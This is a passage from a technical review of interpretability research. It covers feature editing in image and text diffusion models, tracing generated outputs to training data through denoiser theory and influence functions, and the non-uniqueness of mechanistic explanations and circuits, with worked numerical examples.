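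Counting fails in a different way. When prompted for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying the feature for "three" lowered the average to 4.3, while amplifying "five" raised it to 6.4 and "seven" to 8.1. The features evidently follow the order of the numbers, but none sets an exact count.

### Editing an image and explaining it

The strengths of these edits limit what they can explain. In the colour experiment, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, which tests the effect of pushing it strongly in the opposite direction. Multiplying it by zero would instead test whether the original image depended on the feature. Strong edits can also damage the picture. Turning "left" features down and "right" features up by a factor of 10 moved a red object to the right half of the image in 85 per cent of cases, but at a factor of 30, 59 of 80 images were unrecognisable.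 In a reassuring control, suppressing two features that a graph had ranked as unimportant, at a strength of −30, left all 85 images unchanged.

Associations with the object's name outweigh the requested colour, which partly explains the red stop sign. The edits support this explanation, since removing the associations along with the red feature usually fixed the colour. But suppressing the red feature alone fixed only a minority of the stop signs, so this feature can't be the only thing that makes them red. The graphs cover 16 of the network's 57 blocks. They also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why an image position attends to "stop sign".

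The explanation can also depend on the starting noise, so two images from one prompt may need different explanations. For a prompt describing a red apple and a blue cup, the graph for blue contained a few weak red features. Amplifying them turned the cup red in three of five images. In the other two, the graph lacked those features, and the same edit coloured the background. A set of features that works on most images may therefore have had no part in producing a particular one.

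Mazur and colleagues found their cases by looking at roughly 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, then keeping those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They say they did not select cases by whether the later edit succeeded, which makes the edits fairer tests. But we can't estimate from these cases how often a graph would explain an image that a user asked about.

### Diffusion models that write text

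Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps, in any order. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 features at six layers of two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They trained one version on the positions that were still blank and another on those already filled.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse. In early layers of the diffusion models, however, SAEs that kept few features active slightly improved the predictions. Wang and colleagues present this as a favourable result, and it may be useful in practice. But it is ambiguous evidence of faithfulness, because a perfect copy of the activations would leave the predictions unchanged.

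They also compared steering in Dream with steering in Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model. The score is the increase in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model.

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE trained on blanks | Dream, SAE trained on filled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
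| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream scores better than Qwen at every layer except 14, with by far the largest gap at layer 27. But the researchers added the feature to Dream at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, whereas Qwen generated its text in a single left-to-right pass. Adding the feature repeatedly may account for much of the difference, so the scores don't show that Dream's features are closer to the concepts the model uses. Dream's features were also least stable at layer 27, the only one of the six layers where SAEs from the base version worked clearly worse in the version trained to follow instructions.

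Wang and colleagues also used the features to study the order in which Dream fills in tokens. On 800 school mathematics problems, Dream answered 8 per cent correctly when it filled positions in random order. When it started with the positions where it was most confident, it answered 56 or 59 per cent correctly, depending on the measure of confidence. With the two confidence-based orders, features at blank positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while deep-layer features kept changing after a token was fixed. With the random order, features changed less throughout. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help in designing better orders. But they compared only three orders and did not alter the features to see whether accuracy changed, so the patterns may be a by-product of the order rather than a cause of the better answers.

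## Can an output be traced to the training examples behind it?

Because a diffusion model learns to remove noise from a finite set of training examples, the best possible denoiser has an exact formula. Its output is an average of the examples with known weights, so anyone with the data could trace it completely. But a model that used this denoiser would only copy its training data. Trained models also produce new images, and how traceable those are depends on how the models depart from the formula.

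### The exact denoiser

Suppose a program picks one of N training examples x₁, …, x_N at random, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and gives the result z to the denoiser. The denoiser has to guess the original with the smallest expected squared error. The examples are equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the probability that z came from example i is

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − xₖ‖² / 2σ²).

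The expected squared error of a guess D is Σᵢ wᵢ‖D − xᵢ‖². Setting its gradient to zero gives the best guess:

D(z) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

If the two training points are −1 and +1, with σ = 1 and z = 0.5, their squared distances from z are 2.25 and 0.25, so the exponentials are exp(−1.125) ≈ 0.325 and exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.882. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, and the output is 0.73 − 0.27, or about 0.46.

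The weights are nearly equal when there is a lot of noise. At σ = 10, the same input gives weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025. At σ = 0.5, it gives 0.02 and 0.98, and the output is 0.96. Generation starts with strong noise and ends with almost none, so the average narrows to a single training example, which becomes the finished image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as a feedback loop in which an example gains weight as the sample gets closer to it, which moves the sample closer still.

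### Memory retrieval and attention

The same average appears in research on associative memory. A modern Hopfield network, also known as a dense associative memory, stores examples as low points of an energy such as

E(z) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) show in *Memorization to Generalization* that a diffusion model with the exact denoiser has this energy, with the noise variance acting as a temperature. The gradient of E is 2(z − D(z)), so moving z downhill by half the gradient takes it to D(z). The exact denoiser therefore performs one step of memory retrieval.

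Attention has the same form. If we expand the squared distance and drop the term ‖z‖², which is the same for every example, the weights become a softmax over the scores

(z · xᵢ − ½‖xᵢ‖²) / σ².

When the examples all have the same length, the softmax weights depend only on z · xᵢ / σ². In the example the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and their softmax again gives 0.27 and 0.73. An attention layer also compares a query with a list of keys, applies a softmax and returns a weighted sum of values. In the Hopfield network the stored examples serve as both keys and values, but in a language model the keys and values come from the tokens of the current text, so attention weights do not identify training examples.

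### When stored examples give way to new ones

A Hopfield network can also settle into a spurious state, which is a stable state that matches no stored example. For example, if we apply the update repeatedly at σ = 1, the input 0.5 moves to 0.46, then 0.43, and approaches 0, halfway between the two training points. Researchers used to regard spurious states as a defect of memory, but Pham and colleagues argue that in diffusion models they are the first sign of generalisation.

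To test this, they trained image models on 38 subsets of different sizes from each of four data sets: handwritten digits, clothing, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and churches. The smallest subsets had two images. Each model then generated four times as many images as it had trained on. A generated image counted as memorised if it nearly matched a training image, as spurious if it nearly matched another generated image but no training image, and as generalised otherwise.

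As the training sets grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious images were most common at intermediate sizes. One spurious image was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model produced repeatedly although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. When the researchers added noise to images and had the model remove it, the model could recover memorised images from the most noise on average and generalised images from the least. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a tutorial, gives a smaller example with training points on a circle. With two points, the energy minima coincide with the data. With nine, minima begin to appear elsewhere, and with many points all the samples lie close to the circle.

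The theory is less specific than the experiments. For the exact denoiser, spurious states exist only while the noise is strong enough to blur examples together. In the example with two points, the minimum at 0 disappears once σ falls below 1, so it can't be a finished output. The one-sleeved shirt therefore required a network that departs from the formula, and the formula can't be used to predict which shirt will appear. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes an idealised network and present the experiments as evidence that its prediction holds for real ones.

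Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), extends the account to diffusion models that generate text. Pham corrupted passages and measured how many of the damaged tokens were restored by models with about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters. As the training set grew, the models got worse at restoring training passages and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates met. Larger models needed more training data to reach this point. Once the rates are equal, successful restoration can't be used to tell whether a passage was in the training set.

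### Copying patches instead of pictures

Kamb and Ganguli offer a theory that predicts individual images, starting from two limits of convolutional networks. Such a network computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input (locality), and it applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation symmetry). It therefore can't compute the exact weights wᵢ, which depend on the whole image.

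The best denoiser within these limits has its own formula. For each pixel, it compares the noisy patch around that pixel with every training patch of the same size, from any position in any training image. It then averages the central pixels of those training patches, with weights from the same exponential rule. Near the border, where networks usually pad the image with zeros, it compares a patch only with training patches from a matching part of the border.

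Suppose the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3×3. The exact denoiser can produce only those two images, but the patch denoiser can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Images made of vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, for example, so the number of possible images grows exponentially with image size.

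Kamb and Ganguli prove that, in general, each pixel of a finished image equals the central pixel of the closest training patch. Every pixel therefore has a source, but a 32×32 image could have 1,024 different sources, and a patch of plain sky may be only slightly closer to its source than to thousands of other training patches.

They tested the theory on small convolutional networks, first measuring how large a patch the trained network used at each noise level. Given the same starting noise, the theory and the network produced very similar images. For ResNets, the median r² (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.94 on digits, 0.90 on clothing, 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on celebrity faces. For U-Nets, it was 0.89 on digits, 0.93 on clothing and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. (The paper's abstract gives a higher best figure for CIFAR-10, 0.95.) On faces, a version of the theory without translation symmetry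 matched the U-Net better, with an r² of 0.90. That version takes patches only from the same position in the training images, which suits these photographs because the eyes are always in about the same place.

The theory also explains familiar errors such as trousers with three legs, which appeared in both its predictions and the networks' outputs. In the late stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of a garment develop independently.

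Agreement with the patch theory is weaker for networks with attention, which can combine information from anywhere in the image. For a U-Net with attention on CIFAR-10, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) found that agreement for U-Nets with attention and for diffusion transformers peaked early in training, at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data, and then slowly declined.

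Hunt and colleagues also derive that a patch denoiser copies when the noisy patch carries more information about its source than the natural logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, this threshold is about 10.8 nats (15.6 bits), the information needed to single out one image. Copying is more likely with larger patches, weaker noise, or less training data.

### Patches or averages over the whole data set

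Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the locality comes from the images and not from the convolutional design. Their evidence is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input. In one dimension its output is

m + s²(z − m) / (s² + σ²),

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the training data. For images, a covariance matrix replaces s². Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs are strongly correlated, so the filter relies mostly on nearby pixels, much as trained networks do. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, both the filter and the networks use distant pixels on aligned faces, and edits to the training images too small to see can change which pixels a network relies on.

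*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compares the rival formulas with a standard trained network, using the same 1,000 noise samples as starting points. The paper's own formula builds on earlier patch methods and learns how much weight to give each pixel.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 (r²) | Human faces (r²) | Animal faces (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
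| Patches from the same position | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Patches from any position | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' best formula | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The Wiener filter does about as well as the most elaborate formula, although the better patch methods beat it by average squared error on CIFAR-10. Its performance suggests that tracing will be difficult, because the filter uses only the mean and covariance of the data, and each of the 50,000 images contributes only a tiny share to these. If a network works mostly like a Wiener filter, its output can't be traced to a short list of training images.

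The best formula has a different problem, because some of the images it averages were never in the training data. Niedoba and colleagues fitted it to another trained network and added that network's generated images to its sources. Two trained networks still agree with each other much more closely than either agrees with any formula.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, doubt that either locality or data statistics is enough to explain a model's outputs. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them from the same noise. The networks' pooling layers shrink the image, which widens the area each output pixel depends on. The standard network, with three pooling layers, produced fairly realistic new faces. A network with four mostly copied training images, and one with two produced distorted faces. Reducing the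 number of channels blurred the faces without changing the area each pixel depended on. Because the training data were identical, the differences must have come from the networks' design.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Without a reliable formula for a network's output, researchers can ask how the model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the leave-one-out effect of example i as the change in a measured quantity V when the model trains without i. V could be a diffusion model's loss on a generated image or the log-probability a language model assigns to a sentence. Measuring this effect for every training image in CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 training runs.

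Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the model's parameters, g_V the gradient of V, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing example i shifts the best parameters by about H⁻¹gᵢ / N, so V changes by about

Δᵢ ≈ g_V · H⁻¹gᵢ / N.

A model with one parameter θ can learn the average of 0, 1 and 5 by minimising half the squared error. The best θ is 2 and H is 1. The gradient for the example 5 is 2 − 5 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing 5 lowers θ by 1. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the true drop is 1.5. This error becomes negligible with thousands of examples. Deep networks introduce other errors, because training rarely ends at an exact minimum and the loss may have many minima. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence from 2020 that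 influence estimates for deep networks are brittle and depend on the network's settings.

The method also requires a lot of memory and computation. It needs a gradient for every training example, and for a language model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. TRAK, a widely used approximation, works from gradients and was originally intended mainly for supervised learning.

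Newer methods use the structure of diffusion models. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* computes how training examples affect the score function (the negative gradient of the energy) and the generated samples, without estimating how the weights would change. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares gradients, then trains compact embeddings to reproduce the comparison. After that, attribution needs only forward passes through the network, though any errors in the gradient comparison are likely to carry over to the embeddings.

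An example may also matter at some denoising steps and not at others, as the changing weights of the exact denoiser show, and a single score for each example hides this difference.

### Testing the estimates by retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the data and measure each model's loss on the generated image. They also predict each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The method's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, so a score of 1 means the method ordered the subsets perfectly. The test needs far fewer training runs than removing examples one at a time, but it still needs one run per subset, and a hundred runs are impractical for the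 largest models.

A high score has a limited meaning, because the test measures how well each retrained model denoises a given image, not whether the model would generate it. Adding up the scores of individual examples also assumes that they act independently, which duplicates do not. Suppose the exact denoiser has the training points −1, +1 and +1, again with σ = 1 and z = 0.5. Its output is about 0.69. Removing one copy of +1 lowers the output by only 0.23, because the other copy remains. The two separate effects add up to about 0.45, but removing both copies lowers the output by 1.69.

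The leave-one-out effect of an example can also be close to zero when the example has no duplicates, even though the data as a whole determine the image. Hunt and colleagues trained networks on two subsets of a data set with no images in common. Early in training, the networks produced nearly identical images from the same noise. No single image in either subset was necessary, because the network trained on the other subset produced almost the same picture. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same tendency in linear denoisers, where the difference between models trained on separate halves of the data shrinks as the data grow.

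### Verbatim copies

An output is easiest to trace when the model repeats its training data. Pham cites studies by Carlini and colleagues in which language models, given suitable prompts, reproduced passages of their training text word for word, and others in which diffusion models produced near-exact copies of training images. Pham and colleagues also show a case in which Stable Diffusion duplicates the training image paired with the prompt. The energy around this image curves steeply, as it does around memorised images in the small models, and the model produces much the same picture from different starting noise. Pham and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the model copies.

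A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, because a model is unlikely to compose the same hundred words by chance. But if the passage appears on fifty websites, the match doesn't show which copy the model learned from, and removing any one of them might not change the output. A short stock phrase is weaker evidence, since a model could produce it without memorising any particular document.

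### What a source leaves unexplained

Two models can share the same correct list of sources and still compute their outputs very differently. With the training points −1 and +1, σ = 1 and z = 0.5, the exact denoiser returns 0.46 and the Wiener filter returns 0.25. If we remove +1, both return −1, and if we remove −1, both return +1. Removing +1 changes the output more for both denoisers, so a leave-one-out test ranks it as the more influential example for both. But the exact denoiser weights the stored points by their distance from the input, while the Wiener filter multiplies the input by a constant calculated from the mean and variance.

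Photographs of red stop signs in FLUX's training data would be a plausible source of the red stop signs it generates, but identifying them would not show how the association between stop signs and red overrides the word "white" in a prompt.

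## Is there a single right explanation to recover, and how can one be tested?

Two models can give every output the same probability but compute it in different ways, so it may be impossible to tell from outputs alone which explanation is right. Even with full access to the weights, several explanations can pass the usual tests. How serious this is depends on which differences between explanations count as harmless.

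### One distribution, two machines

In a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), one can swap the meaning of "on" and "off" for any hidden unit. Take a unit h with weights wᵢ and bias c, and define h′ = 1 − h. The unit's part of the negative energy becomes

ch + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢh = c + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ − ch′ − Σᵢ vᵢwᵢh′.

The right-hand side describes a unit with weights −wᵢ and bias −c, in a machine with wᵢ added to each visible bias. The leftover constant c shifts every energy equally, so the probabilities stay the same.

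The small machine from earlier, with two weights of 2 and a hidden bias of −3, becomes one with weights of −2, a hidden bias of 3 and visible biases of 2. In both machines, the two visible units are about 2.7 times as likely to be on together as either one is to be on alone, but the hidden units signal opposite conditions.

| Visible units on | Original hidden unit on (%) | Flipped hidden unit on (%) |
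|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 |
| One | 27 | 73 |
| Both | 73 | 27 |

A machine with 100 hidden units has 2¹⁰⁰ versions of this kind, before one counts the ways of renumbering the units.

Calculated from the weights with an exact formula, the effective pairwise coupling between the two visible units is 0.74 in both machines. The values must match because couplings depend only on the probabilities of visible configurations.

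Flipping the hidden unit exchanges the labels "both on" and "not both on" without moving the line between them, but it changes what the unit gets credit for. In the classification RBM with two hidden units, h₁ contributed +1.81 to the log-odds of class A, and removing it changed the classification to B. If we flip h₁, the class biases contribute +3 and the unit contributes −1.19, which still adds up to 1.81. Removing the flipped unit now raises the log-odds of A from 1.19 to 2.38. The two machines agree on every picture, yet h₁ favours A in one and B in the other. This happens because removing a unit means holding it at 0, and the choice of which state to call 0 was arbitrary. The credit given to a hidden unit therefore depends on the particular machine, unlike a coupling, which is a property of the distribution.

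### Rotating latent variables

With continuous latent variables there is an infinite range of alternatives. Suppose a model draws two independent standard Gaussian variables, z₁ for the size of a digit and z₂ for the thickness of its strokes, and a decoder turns them into an image. Now define

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. But changing z₁′ changes both size and thickness. Any other angle works as well, and no number of images is enough to distinguish one angle from another.

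Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that the problem extends beyond Gaussians to any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the variables' joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. Such a transformation can be built by converting each variable to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back. So no method can guarantee to separate the true factors using the data alone, without assumptions about the model or the data.

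The theorem leaves open whether network designs and training procedures may favour the right variables in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven image data sets with known factors. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random seed and training settings than on the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who has only the data.

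### What makes latent variables identifiable

More information can rule out the rotation. Suppose the images come from two groups, and in the second group z₁ has a variance of 4 while z₂ still has a variance of 1. In that group, the rotated variables have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. If we assume that the true latent variables are independent within each group, this correlation rules out z₁′ and z₂′ but not the original pair. This works only if the two variances change by different amounts between groups. If both rise to 4, the rotated pair is also independent within each group and can't be ruled out.

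Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general version in 2020, in which an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording, replaces the group. If the means and variances of n latent variables both depend on the label, 2n + 1 sufficiently different labels identify the variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each. The proof assumes a one-to-one decoder, latent variables that are independent given the label, and a model that matches the data distribution exactly.

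Their identifiable conditional energy-based models drop the assumption of independence. The energy of an input x given a label y is f(x) · g(y), where two networks compute the vectors f(x) and g(y). Comparing two labels gives

log p(x | y) − log p(x | y₀) = −f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) + a term that does not depend on x.

A second model with the same probabilities, but with networks f′ and g′, must give the same left-hand side. If f(x) has n components and the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) for n labels are linearly independent, we can solve for f(x) and get f(x) = A f′(x) + a for a fixed matrix A and vector a. The features are then unique up to this map. The map can still mix features, so labelling them individually requires stronger conditions, for instance that no feature can be negative.

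The same argument applies to the last layer of a language model, because a logit is the product of the final activation and a vector for the token. If two language models have identical next-token probabilities and their token vectors point in enough directions, their final activations differ only by a linear map. But real models never match exactly, and in 2025 Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a very small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and still have dissimilar internal representations. Exact identifiability therefore may not carry over to real models. It also depends on the assumed form of the model, as in Ma and colleagues' 2026 proof for Behavior Learning.

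### Competing circuits

None of these proofs concerns the middle layers of a network, where researchers look for circuits. An explanation there consists of an algorithm and the place in the network that carries it out, and either can be ambiguous.

A network can compute the exclusive or of a and b with three hidden units. Unit h₁ is on when at least one input is on, h₂ and h₃ are each on only when both inputs are on, and the output is on when h₁ − h₂ − h₃ exceeds 0.5. Switching off either h₂ or h₃ alone leaves every answer correct. So {h₁, h₂} and {h₁, h₃} are both complete circuits, and removing a unit from either would make some answers wrong.

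The first of these also has two readings. Its units take the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), but never (0, 1), so "h₁ and not h₂" and "exactly one of h₁ and h₂" both fit the output in every case that occurs. Forcing h₁ off and h₂ on separates the two readings. The output stays off, which favours "h₁ and not h₂", but a critic can object that this combination never occurs naturally.

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for such ambiguities in small MLPs trained on logical functions, where one can list every candidate circuit and algorithm. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and single circuits had several interpretations. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for activity that matched it, several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm matched activity in several places. The counts may not carry over to large models, but large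 models have more units, and nobody can list all their circuits to show that the ambiguity disappears. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, where different methods of analysis can produce distinct circuits for one behaviour, and calls it perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

Several explanations can arguably be correct, each for a different purpose. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a pragmatic researcher may require only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour and help control it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model whose variables can be worked out from the circuit's. Intervening on the circuit and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. This definition allows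 valid explanations at several levels of detail, including the circuit itself, though that is not a useful one.

The exclusive-or network shows why I would limit this tolerance. Either small circuit is enough to predict the network's answers, but removing h₂ will not disable the behaviour, because h₃ does the same job. The two circuits are compatible, and a full account includes both. Other rival explanations imply conflicting results for the same intervention, and at most one of those can be right.

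### Can any algorithm be found in any network?

The standard intervention test copies an internal value from one run of a network to another. One task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses a single internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. If a network works this way, copying that variable from a sentence where the person named first is the giver should change the answer here to "Kristi".

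To find the variable, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations so that one part of the result holds the variable. They swap that part between runs, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

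- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Given the second and third assumptions, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It identifies which two inputs a swap combines and outputs an activation that produces the required answer.

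The experiments went further than the theorem, succeeding even where the last assumption fails. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with every model. In randomly initialised models, which can't do the task, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time. A high score can therefore reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network does.

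One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, their success rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, while a flexible map was near-perfect from the start. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, which makes the restriction less of a drawback. The other reply is to require that maps generalise. The flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed on names absent from training, so they had not captured a general rule about givers and receivers. Sutter and colleagues accept that generalisation matters and describe the perfect map in their proof as extreme overfitting.

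Linear maps can also produce misleading explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Replacing the activity along that halfway direction in a sentence about a man with the activity from a sentence about a woman can then change "is" to "are", as if gender controlled the verb. Makelov and colleagues built a similar case, but this one combines two unrelated concepts, and the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb.

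The paper also reports such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful. In the imagined model, changing the false feature's two components separately can expose it, because changing the gender neuron alone has no effect on the verb. Wu and colleagues, replying to Makelov and colleagues, argued that using directions a model normally ignores is not a fault in itself. Their argument defends some unusual interventions, but it doesn't make "gender controls the verb" a true account of the unedited model.

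### The cost of finding a circuit

Even if one circuit is clearly the best, finding it may be impractical. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turn questions about circuits in MLPs into exact computational problems, such as finding the smallest set of units that reproduces an output on their own. They prove that many of these problems are intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows manageably with network size. Approximation is not always possible either. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report a proof that the task they studied is inapproximable.

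These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some more modest questions are tractable. For example, one can delete units one at a time, as long as the output for a given input stays the same, until no single remaining unit can be removed. A smaller circuit may still exist elsewhere in the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees, but a guarantee that one circuit works does not prove that no other circuit does.

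### Networks with known parts

Researchers can test an interpretability method when they know the right answer in advance, as physicists did with RBMs and magnets. For language models, no such answer is known, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a five-layer model whose parts are known and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activity.

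Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the middle layer's output with a transcoder trained to imitate the layer itself. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, matching the true layer. For each neuron, they measured the cosine similarity between its true output vector and the closest learned one.

| Method | Reconstruction error (%) | Average similarity to the true vectors |
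|---|---|---|
| SAE | 3.8 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0 | 0.709 |

The SAE found directions other than the true vectors, even though it could represent them and reproduced the output with little error, so good reconstruction was not enough to identify the parts. The transcoder did better, but its similarity of 0.709 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

The comparison could favour the transcoder because it has the same form as the layer it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other rules for choosing the active features, and the transcoder again scored higher, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with four active features. But it still shares the layer's basic structure of two weight matrices with a sparse step between them, so its advantage may be smaller for networks built differently.

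They also traced circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons preserves 95 per cent of that probability when all other MLP neurons are off. One of the 11 responds to hunger, and pushing it strongly in the opposite direction sharply lowers the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons also preserved 95 per cent of the probability, and the median size was 12.

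The circuits may not be unique. With the 11 neurons off and the rest on, "eat" keeps about a fifth of its probability, so other neurons contribute to the same answer. The search also examines only a tiny fraction of the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁶ sets of twelve that the model's 40,960 MLP neurons can form. The circuits are therefore still candidates, although their neurons are known to be part of the computation.

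In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 7.8 per cent. The two networks behaved nearly the same but had very different parts. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one dense neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two unrelated verbal patterns. A person who studied only the dense layer would be trying to recover parts that exist in the sparse network.

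The testbed's neurons track only simple features, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size. Because the test is easy, a method that fails it has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that a method works.

### Random networks as a baseline

A random baseline can test an interpretability method even when the correct explanation is unknown. Researchers apply the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so any success there can't be evidence of learned structure.

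Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested 100 features from each SAE using a common automated score. A language model first describes a feature. It then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether those tokens activate the feature.

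Random networks scored worse than trained ones in small models, but the gap narrowed with size, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell close to chance. The score therefore detects some structure, but not necessarily structure that the network learned.

A likely reason is that a random network still maps the same token to similar activations. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is easy to describe, whether or not training produced it. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is low when the feature responds to one or a few tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, as one would expect of more abstract features, but tended to stay low in random networks. Entropy therefore shows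 a difference that the automated score does not, although a feature that responds to many unrelated tokens would also have high entropy.

Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the gap that Heap and colleagues found in their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text differs from chess because individual words are rare and already carry meaning, so a random network can pass on interpretable structure from its input.

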